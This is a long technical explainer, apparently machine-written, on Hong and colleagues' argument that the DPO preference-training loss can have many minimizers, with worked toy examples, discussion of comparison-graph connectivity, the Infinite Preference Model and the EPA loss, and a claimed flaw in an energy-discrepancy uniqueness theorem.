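# The Energy-Based Preference Model of Hong et al. and the Non-Unique Minimizers of DPO

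## DPO, the Bradley–Terry model and what the paper claims

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on preferences. Each training example is a prompt with two responses and a record of which one a person, or another model standing in for a person, preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, engineers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high rewards from it. DPO instead trains the language model directly on the pairs with an ordinary classification loss. Much of its appeal came from a mathematical argument that it gives the same result as RLHF.

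*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the DPO loss can have many minimizers, only one of which is the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective. DPO may therefore reach the lowest possible loss without finding that policy. Yuzhong Hong, Hanshan Zhang, Junwei Bao, Hongfei Jiang and Yang Song posted a preprint in December 2024 and presented the paper at the 42nd International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. It appears in volume 267 of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research. All of them except Zhang also co-wrote *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Fan, Hong and colleagues), which lists their affiliation as Zuoyebang Education Technology, a Beijing company.

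### The RLHF objective and its one optimum

Write x for a prompt and y for a response. The policy π is the language model in training, and it gives a probability π(y|x) to every response. The reference policy π_ref is the frozen copy from which training starts. A reward r(x, y) measures how good the response is. For each prompt, the RLHF objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

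The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. Without that penalty, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the policy could drift to responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

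This objective has exactly one maximizer, and finding it takes only a few lines. Since both terms are averages over the same responses, they merge into one:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. Its only job is to make the probabilities add up to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of π_r gives

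β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which by Gibbs' inequality happens only when π and π_r are the same distribution. So the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales.

For example, suppose β = 1 and a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and rewards 0, log 2 and log 4. The multipliers are then 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which sum to Z = 2. Dividing by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

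### Slope-1 linearity

Taking logarithms of the formula for π_r and rearranging gives

β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

For a policy with parameters θ, the quantity of the form on the left is the log-ratio reward, r_θ(x, y). At the optimum it equals the true reward plus something that depends on the prompt alone:

r_θ(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x).

Hong and colleagues call this condition slope-1 linearity because a plot of the log-ratio reward against the true reward for all responses to one prompt would be a straight line of slope 1. In the toy case, the log-ratio rewards are −0.69, 0 and 0.69, each 0.69 below the true reward.

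Only one policy satisfies slope-1 linearity, because probabilities must sum to one and this fixes the constant C(x). Any policy that satisfies the condition has the form π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · exp(C(x)/β). Summing over all responses gives 1 = Z(x) · exp(C(x)/β), so C(x) = −β log Z(x) and the policy is π_r. A policy therefore satisfies slope-1 linearity exactly when it is the RLHF optimum. None of this is in dispute. Hong and colleagues reproduce the proofs for completeness and credit them to Rafailov and colleagues and to earlier work by Korbak and colleagues.

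The condition requires more than a correct ranking. If the log-ratio reward were twice the true reward, it would rank every response correctly, but the corresponding policy would be optimal for β/2 rather than β. The condition must also hold for every response to the prompt, including those no annotator saw.

### From preferences to the DPO loss

Nobody observes the true reward. What the data contain is choices, and the Bradley–Terry model is the usual bridge from one to the other. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry's formal treatment of 1952; sports analysts and psychometricians have long used it to rank competitors or items from pairwise results. Each competitor has a positive strength, and one beats another with probability equal to its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If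 the strength of a response is the exponential of its reward, the model becomes

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. In the toy case C has strength 4 and A has strength 1, so people prefer C to A four times in five.

This assumption about people may not hold. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce cyclic preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The dispute over DPO's minimizers is separate and arises even if the assumption holds exactly.

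The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences of rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the preference probabilities. DPO uses this to eliminate the partition function Z(x), which would require a sum over every possible response. It rearranges the equation for π_r to express the reward as r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), then substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The term β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels, which leaves the preference probability written entirely in terms of the optimal policy and the reference policy. In the toy case, the optimal policy doubles the probability of C and halves that of A, so the probability of preferring C to A is 2/(2 + 0.5), again four in five.

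It remains to replace the unknown optimal policy with the policy in training and to fit it to the recorded preferences. With y_w for the preferred response of a pair and y_l for the dispreferred one, the DPO loss is

L_DPO = −E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))].

This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model, so a minimizer is a maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), a choice of parameters that makes the observed preferences as probable as possible. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with larger changes for pairs that the log-ratio reward currently ranks in the wrong order.

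The expectation can mean two things, and the argument depends on the difference. The sample loss, which engineers compute, averages over a finite dataset. The population loss averages over the whole distribution that pairs and preferences come from, as if the data were unlimited. Hong and colleagues criticize the population loss, which they call the "ideal" DPO loss. This is harder than criticizing the sample loss, because a flaw in the population loss would remain even with more data from the same source.

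### The disputed step

For each pair of responses in the data, the contribution to the population loss is smallest when σ(r_θ(x, y₁) − r_θ(x, y₂)) equals the true share of people who prefer y₁. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this happens only when the difference in log-ratio rewards equals the difference in true rewards, because σ is strictly increasing. The RLHF optimum π_r satisfies this condition for every pair, so it is always among the minimizers of the DPO loss if the language model is flexible enough to represent it.

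Getting from "among the minimizers" to "the minimizer" is the step that the paper disputes. Hong and colleagues accept that the MLE satisfies slope-1 linearity if it exists and is unique. They deny that DPO guarantees the uniqueness. Whether it holds depends on which pairs of responses come up for comparison, and a response that never appears in any pair is enough to break it. (The abstract puts the consequence a little too strongly when it calls the RLHF optimum possibly "unattainable". DPO can still land on it; the loss simply gives no reason to prefer it to the other minimizers.)

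In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues write that their reparameterization allows "the exact recovery of the optimal policy". They also write that guarantees for the MLE usually need extra identifiability constraints, and that DPO inherits the consistency of Bradley–Terry estimation only under suitable assumptions about the preference data. The constraint they supply deals with the constant that depends only on the prompt. They group rewards that differ only by such a constant into classes, and prove that each class contains exactly one reward that a policy can express as a log-ratio. This establishes which member of a class DPO will pick, but not whether the data determine a single class. Hong and colleagues focus on this second question, and challenge an assumption that the 2023 paper mentions in passing and never connects to how people collect preference pairs.

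The assumption is safe in some settings. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO optimum exists and is unique when a prompt has finitely many responses and the sampling procedure gives each of them positive probability. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) uses Lester Ford's 1957 result that the Bradley–Terry solution is unique if the comparison graph is strongly connected. The graph's nodes are responses and its edges record which response beat which, so strong connectivity means that a chain of wins leads from any response to any other. But a language model can produce token sequences of any length, and a preference dataset typically holds a handful of responses per prompt.

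Other researchers have since challenged the same equivalence on other grounds. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO can miss its target even when it minimizes the population loss exactly, because the policy class is too restricted to contain that target. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) comes closer to the complaint about minimizers. It identifies a "likelihood underdetermination" in DPO, where the loss does not determine the absolute probabilities of responses, and attributes this to an oversimplified regularizer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence fails when the reference policy favors a dispreferred response so strongly that even the RLHF optimum still favors it. Z(x) cancels regardless of what the reference policy favors, so their argument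 seems to concern whether that optimum is worth reaching, and how training gets stuck on the way, more than uniqueness.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

Hong and colleagues first claim that the DPO loss may have several minimizers, only one of which satisfies slope-1 linearity. This is a mathematical claim, so a single valid counterexample establishes it, and benchmark scores have no bearing on it. In support, they also report that after DPO training, the log-ratio rewards of responses taken from unrelated prompts were not much lower than those of ordinary dispreferred responses, although their true rewards must be far lower. That is good evidence that the trained model did not satisfy the linearity, but it doesn't show that non-uniqueness was the cause, since a finite dataset and a short training run could have the same effect.

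The second claim is that an energy-based preference model, called the Infinite Preference Model, always has a unique MLE, which equals the RLHF optimum. The evidence is again a proof, so its assumptions and the model it describes need checking. That model's likelihood involves a sum over infinitely many responses, which nobody can compute.

Hong et al. train a substitute, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), and their third claim, which only experiments can support, is that EPA does better than DPO on open benchmarks. They ran the experiments on a Mistral model with seven billion parameters, and also measured directly how closely each method approaches slope-1 linearity on 500 scored test prompts. The published abstract presents the benchmark gains as "validating the theoretical superiority" of the energy-based model. Benchmarks can't establish that, because EPA could beat DPO for reasons unrelated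 to unique minimizers, such as the extra negative examples it trains on. Hong et al. were more careful about another claim in the ICML abstract, where they dropped the 2024 preprint's assertion that EPA's approximation error almost surely vanishes with enough negatives.

Hong and colleagues also limit their criticism of the Bradley–Terry model to its use for DPO's implicit rewards. In the lay summary on the ICML page, they write that the model "performs adequately for the general purpose of training reward models". In their appendix, they explain that a conventional reward model has only needed to rank responses correctly, whereas a log-ratio reward must match the true reward up to a constant. This distinction is perhaps less sharp than they suggest, because a separate reward model fitted to the same pairs also has to score responses that nobody compared, and reinforcement learning then trains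 the policy on those scores.

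## The proof that the DPO loss can have many minimizers

The counterexample is Proposition B.5, in an appendix. Hong and colleagues prove that if some response y* to a prompt never appears in any pair, the population DPO loss has either no minimizer or infinitely many.

### The construction

Start with any policy π that minimizes the loss. Pick a number k between 0 and 1, multiply the probability of every response except y* by k, and give y* the probability that this frees:

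π̃(y|x) = k · π(y|x) for every y other than y*,

π̃(y*|x) = k · π(y*|x) + (1 − k).

The new probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, and they sum to k + (1 − k) = 1, so π̃ is a genuine policy. To see what happens to the loss, note that multiplying a probability by k adds β log k to the log-ratio reward. Every response other than y* gets exactly this addition. The loss depends only on differences between the log-ratio rewards of paired responses, and y* is in no pair, so β log k cancels everywhere. The loss is the same as before, which makes π̃ a minimizer too. Any k between 0 and 1 will do, hence the infinity of minimizers. (Hong and colleagues set β = 1 and write k as the exponential of a negative constant, but the algebra is the same.)

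Requiring the probabilities to sum to one does not make the minimizer unique, because it gives only one equation for two unknown constants, one shared by all the responses that appear in pairs and one for y* alone. In slope-1 linearity, the same requirement fixes C(x) because C(x) is the only unknown constant.

The last step of the proof requires that some setting of the neural network's parameters produces π̃. Hong and colleagues get this by assuming "the full representation capacity of a large neural network".

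### Three responses, one comparison

In an example with β = 1, a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, whose reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Annotators compare only a and b, and prefer a 75% of the time. Because a and b have the same reference probability, the difference between their log-ratio rewards is log(π(a)/π(b)). The model's predicted chance that a wins is then π(a)/(π(a) + π(b)). The loss is smallest when this equals 0.75, which happens when a is three times as likely as b. The minimum loss is −0.75 log 0.75 − 0.25 log 0.25 ≈ 0.562.

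This calculation doesn't involve c, so every policy that makes a three times as likely as b reaches the same minimum, however much probability it gives to c. The table lists five such policies. In Bradley–Terry terms, a has strength 3 and b has strength 1, and the third column gives the strength c would need for the policy to be the RLHF optimum. The last column shows how far the policy falls short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective if c is actually only as good as b. This shortfall is β times the KL divergence of the policy from the optimum.

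| Policy (a, b, c) | DPO loss | Strength of c that would make it optimal | Shortfall if c is as good as b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.562 | 0 | 0.12 |
| (0.667, 0.222, 0.111) | 0.562 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.562 | 2 | 0.03 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.562 | 12 | 0.69 |
| (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) | 0.562 | 192 | 1.95 |

If c is as good as b, we find the optimal policy by multiplying the reference probabilities of a, b and c by 3, 1 and 1 and dividing by the total, 1.8, which gives (0.667, 0.222, 0.111). If c is worthless, with a reward of minus infinity, the optimal policy is (0.75, 0.25, 0). The policy in the last row also minimizes the DPO loss, but it would be optimal only if people preferred c to a about 98% of the time. It produces c 96% of the time, even if c is worthless.

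Each row is the RLHF optimum for some value of c's reward, and the annotators' choices between a and b are compatible with all of those values. The data lack information about c, and no other way of fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these pairs could supply it without a further assumption.

### Which comparisons would be enough

The non-uniqueness disappears if the comparison graph is connected. Each edge fixes the difference between two rewards, so adding the differences along a path fixes the reward difference between any two responses it joins. In a connected graph, this leaves only one constant per prompt undetermined, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one determines it. Fang and colleagues give the standard version of this result, in which the Bradley–Terry scores are identifiable if the graph is connected and a linear constraint removes the common constant.

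If the graph is disconnected, the construction applies to whole connected pieces. Suppose annotators compare a with b and c with d, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other. Every response appears in the data, but the DPO loss does not determine how probability is divided between the two pairs. Proposition B.5 covers the special case in which one piece is a single response.

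For the population loss, the edge-by-edge argument works for infinitely many responses just as it does for three, provided that the Bradley–Terry model holds with finite rewards and the network can represent the optimum. Connectivity is then necessary and sufficient for a unique minimizer. Hong and colleagues write that nobody knows such a condition for infinitely many responses, which seems too pessimistic here.

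Finite samples are harder to handle because the observed win rates may be far from the true ones. If a response has won all its comparisons, it has no finite best score, since raising its score always makes the data more probable. Ford's condition rules this out by requiring a chain of wins from any response to any other. Fang and colleagues explain that the loss is then strictly convex and grows without limit in every direction that changes the differences between scores, so it has exactly one finite minimum.

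One of Hong et al.'s examples seems to belong here. They list, among the causes of multiple minimizers, the case where every candidate is compared only with one shared winner. The comparison graph is then a star, which is connected. If the shared winner wins most but not all of the time, the population minimizer is unique, and if it always wins, there is no finite minimizer. Hong et al. refer readers to Bong and Rinaldo (2022) for the loosest known sufficient conditions, but do not apply them to DPO, which they consider outside their scope.

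Hong and colleagues call a distribution of pairs in which some response can never appear "very likely", but this depends on how engineers draw the responses. A language model normally gives every token, and so every finite sequence, a positive probability. If engineers sample both responses from it with no restrictions, every pair is possible, the graph is complete and the proposition does not apply. In practice they cap the length of responses and often exclude unlikely tokens, so some sequences cannot occur. With unrestricted sampling, the population loss would have a unique minimizer, but no realistic amount of data could locate it, because most sequences are so improbable that no dataset will ever contain them.

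### Missing coverage and infinite reward gaps

Missing coverage, the defect in Proposition B.5, is easy to confuse with two other ways in which preference data fail to determine rewards. First, rewards that differ only by a common constant fit the data equally well, which is harmless because they lead to the same policy. The second problem is more serious, and *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) described it before Hong and colleagues wrote. If a always beats b in the data, fitting the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap between their rewards. The DPO solution then gives b a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty for moving away from the reference policy has no effect.

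This happens by chance when there are few labels. If people prefer a to b 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favor a about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Suppose that in the three-response example one annotator compares a with b once and picks a. The loss is then log(1 + π(b)/π(a)), which keeps falling as the probability of b goes to zero, even though b should be a third as likely as a.

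Real datasets are mostly of this kind. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each response typically takes part in just one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. They contrast this with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons. With one labelled pair per prompt, the comparison graph has a single edge, and the win goes only one way. It fails both the connectivity condition and Ford's. (Strictly, Proposition B.5 does not apply to such a sample loss, because it presupposes that a minimizer exists.)

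The two defects need different remedies. More labels on a and b would bring the observed win rate toward its true value and close the infinite gap, but no number of them would provide information about c. This refutes the claim that enough data must lead to the RLHF optimum. Hong and colleagues go a little too far in taking it to refute "a popular claim that DPO will work better given enough data", because extra labels still improve the ratio between a and b.

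Azar and colleagues propose a loss called IPO, which uses a squared error to pull the difference in log-ratio rewards toward a finite target, so the difference stays finite even when the labels are unanimous. They prove that IPO has a unique optimum, but only under the assumption that the policy that generates the pairs gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy. If c never appeared in a pair, IPO would constrain its probability no more than DPO does.

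Fang and colleagues also mention penalizing large scores (ridge regularization), which guarantees a unique solution whatever the outcomes of the comparisons. But the unique solution may not recover the true scores. In the classical model, the penalty gives a score of zero to an item that nobody compared, and there is no reason its true score should be zero.

### What was new, and what later work assumes

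The statistical problem behind the proposition is old. Hong and colleagues call it well known and relate it to the study of dataset coverage in reinforcement learning. The coverage condition in the IPO theorem also predates their paper, although Azar and colleagues did not attach a similar condition to DPO. They wrote that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and the fitted reward is optimal, the optimizers of DPO and RLHF "perfectly coincide". Hong and colleagues add the application to DPO and an explicit recipe for other valid policies with the same loss.

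Work published in 2026 assumes or measures coverage. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, ask which pairs to send to annotators when generating responses is cheap and labelling is expensive. They assume that the chosen pairs carry some information about every direction in parameter space and, separately, that the population DPO loss has a unique minimizer. They also confine the parameters to directions that some pair in the candidate pool could reveal, which excludes the three-response example. Under these assumptions, they prove that the trained policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n labels, multiplied by a factor that grows when the pairs carry little information about directions that matter for the policy.

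Their simulations suggest that this factor matters. When the reference policy was very uneven and the rewards were close, choosing pairs in proportion to the reference probabilities worked poorly and hardly improved with a larger budget. Choosing pairs uniformly worked better, and their optimized design worked best. They concede that the coverage conditions may hold only approximately for large language models.

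Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus an average of KL divergences between true and predicted preferences, taken only over pairs that annotators compare. If the model can represent the true preferences, a minimizer therefore reproduces them on those pairs. This guarantee doesn't extend to pairs that are never compared, which is consistent with Proposition B.5.

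### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to pick out good ones. This might seem to remove the problem, since any increasing transformation of the true reward would then be enough, and the stricter condition of slope-1 linearity would be unnecessary.

A correct ranking is enough for choosing the best of several finished responses. In DPO, though, the log-ratio reward also determines the policy's probabilities. Suppose c's true strength is 2, between those of b and a, so that the optimum is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Every minimizer that implies a strength for c between 1 and 3 ranks the three responses correctly, but the probability it gives to c can be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27. The same concern applies to conventional RLHF with a KL penalty, because the size of the rewards determines how far the policy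 moves.

The pairs also don't determine the rank of a response that nobody compared. Among the minimizers in the table, c ranks first under (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and last under (0.75, 0.25, 0). Even getting only the order right therefore requires some way to generalize from a and b to c.

### Which minimizer training reaches

Training starts from the reference policy and follows the gradient, which already rules out most of the minimizers in the table. Suppose that each of the three responses has its own adjustable score, with probabilities given by the usual softmax. Each gradient step raises the score of a, lowers that of b by the same amount and leaves that of c unchanged. Training ends at roughly (0.617, 0.206, 0.178), which implies a reward for c exactly halfway between those of a and b. If c resembles the other two, this is a sensible guess, and if c is as good as b, the shortfall is only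 about 0.02. If c is gibberish, the policy still produces it 18% of the time. The starting point and the way the scores are set up determine which minimizer training reaches, since the loss is equally low at all of them.

Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit overfitting, and it does keep the gap between a and b from growing without end. But the score of c stays at its initial value no matter when training stops.

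Real networks do not have a separate score for each response. The two responses in a pair may each have a minuscule probability under the reference policy, so changing only their scores would barely change the model's behavior. Nearly all the useful effect of DPO comes from shared parameters, through which a comparison between a and b also changes the probability of c.

Parameter sharing can restore uniqueness. Suppose the architecture forces the log-ratio reward to be a constant plus a multiple of a feature that is 1 for response a and 0 for b and c. The comparison between a and b then fixes the multiple, and c must have the same log-ratio reward as b, so (0.667, 0.222, 0.111) is the only minimizer. Sun and colleagues rely on this kind of generalization when they prove that a neural reward model can learn preference probabilities from sparse comparisons if the true reward is a sufficiently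 smooth function of a known numerical representation of each prompt and response.

Pukdee and colleagues turn the idea into a measure of connectivity that depends on the class of models as well as on the pairs. For any two reward functions in the class, they divide the average squared disagreement about compared pairs by the variance of the functions' difference over the responses of interest. The measure is the lowest such ratio. It is zero when two functions agree on every compared pair but differ elsewhere, as in the three-response example. When every response can be scored independently, the measure reduces to an ordinary test of whether the graph is connected. For a linear model, it can be positive even if many responses never appear in a pair. Their bound on estimation error grows as the measure shrinks. In small simulations with 16 items and a two-layer network, accuracy was reliably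 poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

This weakens Proposition B.5 in practice, because the assumption of full representation capacity poorly describes a network that generalizes. Under the same assumption, DPO would teach a model nothing about prompts outside its training set, since the loss places no constraint on them. Yet dropping the assumption does not restore the guarantee, because a restricted model may have a single minimizer that is wrong. If c in the last example were worthless, the shared feature would still force the policy to produce it 11% of the time, and no number of further comparisons between a and b would correct this.

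## The energy-based model and its uniqueness guarantee

An energy-based model gives every possible item a number, called its energy, and makes the item's probability proportional to exp(−energy). In the Infinite Preference Model (IPM) of Hong and colleagues, the items are all possible responses to a prompt, and the energy of a response is minus its reward:

p(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)), with the sum over every response y′.

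Hong et al. interpret p(y|x) as the probability that people prefer y to all other responses, whereas π(y|x) is the probability that the language model writes y. In the example with responses a, b and c, a has strength 3 and b has strength 1. If c also has strength 1, people prefer a 60% of the time, b 20% and c 20%. The optimal policy has different probabilities, (0.667, 0.222, 0.111), because it also depends on the reference policy.

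Earlier theoretical work on RLHF had used the same distribution, but Hong and colleagues believe they are the first to fit it to preference data. Their model differs from the one in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025), which assigns an energy to the possible reward values of a single response.

### Theorem 3.1

To fit the IPM, replace the true reward with the log-ratio reward:

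q_θ(y|x) = exp(r_θ(x, y)) / Σ exp(r_θ(x, y′)).

Maximum likelihood then means minimizing −Σ p(y|x) log q_θ(y|x). This equals the entropy of p, which training cannot change, plus KL(p ‖ q_θ). By Gibbs' inequality, the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when q_θ and p are the same distribution. Taking logarithms of q_θ = p gives

r_θ(x, y) − log Σ exp(r_θ(x, y′)) = r(x, y) − log Σ exp(r(x, y′)).

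Both sums depend only on the prompt, so this is slope-1 linearity, which only the RLHF optimum satisfies. That optimum is therefore the IPM's unique maximum likelihood estimator.

The proof needs both sums to be finite. Hong and colleagues ensure this for the true reward with two assumptions, which they call mild: only finitely many responses have any chance of being people's favorite, and the reward of every other response tends to minus infinity. The second assumption is stronger than it looks, because a reward of minus infinity overrides the KL penalty, as unanimous labels do in DPO, and the optimal policy then never produces the response. A language model that gives every sequence a positive probability can approach this optimum but not reach it.

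Hong and colleagues point out that other assumptions would also work. It's enough for the exponentials of the rewards to have a finite sum, but even this is a strong condition. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of possible responses by 32,000, so typical rewards would have to fall by more than log 32,000, or about 10.4, per token.

### Full knowledge against partial coverage

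When people's favorite response is either y₁ or y₂, the IPM gives y₁ a probability of exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The two models therefore make the same assumption about how rewards produce choices between two responses.

The difference is in the data. Theorem 3.1 assumes that we know how often each response, including c, is people's favorite. If c is the favorite 20% of the time, its strength must be 1. DPO would also find this value if annotators compared c with a or b. If annotators could choose only between a and b, the IPM would leave c's reward undetermined, just as DPO does. The theorem therefore compares full and partial knowledge of preferences more than it compares two models of preference.

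The IPM's advantage depends on the sum including every possible response, not on there being infinitely many. Hong and colleagues instead attribute it to the "infinity in the sum", but their proof works equally well when there are only three possible responses.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every log-ratio reward is 0 and every term of the sum is exp(0) = 1. The sum over infinitely many responses therefore diverges, and q_θ is not a probability distribution. Capping the response length makes the sum finite, but it is still enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a cap of 100 tokens, there are about 10^450 possible responses, and the initial model makes each of them equally likely to be people's favorite. If only a modest number are good, the log-ratio reward of a typical garbled response has to fall about 1,000 below that of a good one before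 the good ones dominate the sum. With β = 0.01, the value that Hong and colleagues use in their main comparisons, the garbled response's log-probability would have to fall by about 100,000 more than that of a good response, which is far more than any realistic training run achieves.

### From the IPM to a loss that engineers can compute

Since nobody can compute the sum, Hong and colleagues need a substitute for the likelihood. The classical approach is to draw samples from the model during training, which is slow and often inaccurate. They instead use energy discrepancy, from the workshop paper *Training Discrete Energy-Based Models with Energy Discrepancy* (Schröder, Ou and colleagues, 2023).

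The method starts with a preferred response y and perturbs it into something less informative, z. The energy discrepancy is

E[log Σ p(z|y′) exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))],

where the sum covers every response y′ that could have produced z. Minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing the probability with which the model recovers the original y from z. The partition function cancels, because the model only has to weigh the candidates for y against each other. The preprint's Theorem 3.2 states that the energy discrepancy has a unique minimizer, which is the optimal IPM, as long as z leaves some uncertainty about y (formally, the conditional variance of y given z must be positive).

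The sum may still be too long to compute, so the next step is to sample it. For each preferred response, engineers draw M negatives from the responses that could have produced z, and compute

log(1 + Σ exp(r_θ(x, y_j) − r_θ(x, y))) − log M, with the sum over the M negatives y_j.

The 1 inside the logarithm is an addition to the energy discrepancy. Schröder and colleagues add such a constant because the sampled estimate is biased, and training might otherwise lower the loss through the bias instead of learning the distribution. Its effect shrinks as M grows, but with three negatives and equal rewards it makes up a quarter of the sum inside the logarithm. Theorem 3.3 in the preprint states that the sampling error almost surely vanishes as the numbers of positives and negatives go to infinity, under a condition on how the negatives are drawn.

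### The EPA loss and its gradient

Dropping the constant log M and rearranging turns the sampled loss into the negative logarithm of a softmax. Energy Preference Alignment (EPA) has this form, with a particular choice of negatives. For pairwise data, the loss on example i of a batch is

−log [exp(r_θ(x_i, y_w,i)) / Σ_j (exp(r_θ(x_i, y_w,j)) + exp(r_θ(x_i, y_l,j)))],

where j takes the value i and the numbers of some randomly chosen other examples. The dispreferred response to the same prompt is the strong negative. Each of the other examples supplies two weak negatives, its preferred and its dispreferred response, both of which answer a different prompt. The general form allows any number of either kind:

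−log [exp(r_θ(x, y_w)) / (exp(r_θ(x, y_w)) + Σ_strong exp(r_θ(x, y_s)) + Σ_weak exp(r_θ(x, y_k)))].

With one strong negative and no weak ones, EPA is exactly DPO, because the fraction exp(r_θ(x, y_w)) / (exp(r_θ(x, y_w)) + exp(r_θ(x, y_l))) equals σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l)).

The gradient for one example is

−β Σ s_n (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_n|x)), with the sum over all negatives y_n,

where s_n is the share of negative n in the denominator. A training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers those of the negatives, most strongly for the negatives with the highest log-ratio rewards. At the start all the shares are equal. In DPO the single negative has a weight of 1/2. With one strong and two weak negatives, each has a weight of 1/4, so the upward push on the preferred response grows from 1/2 to 3/4 while the downward push on the strong negative halves. As the weak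 negatives become less likely, their shares shrink and the gradient approaches that of DPO. Hong and colleagues therefore describe the weak negatives as a regularizer, which stops DPO from drifting toward responses that make no sense for the prompt.

### A condition missing from Theorem 3.2

Theorem 3.2 is false as the preprint states it. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and people's favorite is a 40% of the time, b 20%, c 30% and d 10%. Suppose also that the perturbation shows only which block, {a, b} or {c, d}, contains the response. Two candidates always remain, so the conditional variance is positive. But the energy discrepancy then depends only on the reward differences between a and b and between c and d. Any model with ratios of 2 to 1 in the first block and 3 to 1 in the second minimizes it, including one that gives a, b, c and d probabilities of 2%, 1%, 72.75% and 24.25%.

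This energy discrepancy equals the population DPO loss when annotators compare a only with b and c only with d, and each pair appears with the probability that it contains a person's favorite. So if Theorem 3.2 were true, DPO would have a unique minimizer here, even though the comparison graph is disconnected.

The error comes from the workshop paper, whose theorem has the same weak condition. Schröder and colleagues show that a second minimizer would require some non-constant function of y that z determines. They conclude that z would have to determine y itself, but this doesn't follow, because z can determine y's block without determining y.

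The companion paper, *Energy Discrepancies* (2023), states the correct condition in its appendix. It calls two items neighbors if the same z could have come from either, and requires a chain of neighbors between any two items. This is again a connectivity condition, so energy discrepancy and DPO need the same kind of coverage to have a unique minimizer.

The workshop paper's experiments suggest that violating the condition sometimes hurts performance. One perturbation replaced each block of pixels in a black-and-white image with its average, so no chain connects images with different block averages. On static MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this perturbation gave a negative log-likelihood of 168 (lower is better), compared with 95 and 90 for the other two perturbations. On the Caltech Silhouettes images, it gave 502, compared with 96 and 118. But on seven synthetic problems, it did about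 as well as the others.

The 90 and 118 come from a perturbation that also breaks the condition. It flips one pixel to get z and one more to get each negative, so no chain connects an image with an even number of white pixels to one with an odd number. It still beat random pixel noise, which satisfies the condition, on three of the four image datasets. Only one constant is undetermined here, and a network that generalizes across images can apparently determine it. Parameter sharing can make up for DPO's lack of a uniqueness guarantee in the same way.

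*Energy Discrepancies* also requires the data distribution to give every item a positive probability. This conflicts with the IPM, for which Hong and colleagues assume that all but finitely many responses have zero probability. The difference matters in practice because energy discrepancy is particularly sensitive to such gaps. When Schröder and colleagues applied it directly to images, which occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, the energies were low on the data and diverged rapidly everywhere else. They had to use a compressed representation of the images instead, and they left text to future work.

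### From the theorems to EPA

Even if Theorem 3.2 were corrected, the guarantee would not apply to EPA, because EPA doesn't draw its positives and negatives as the theorems require.

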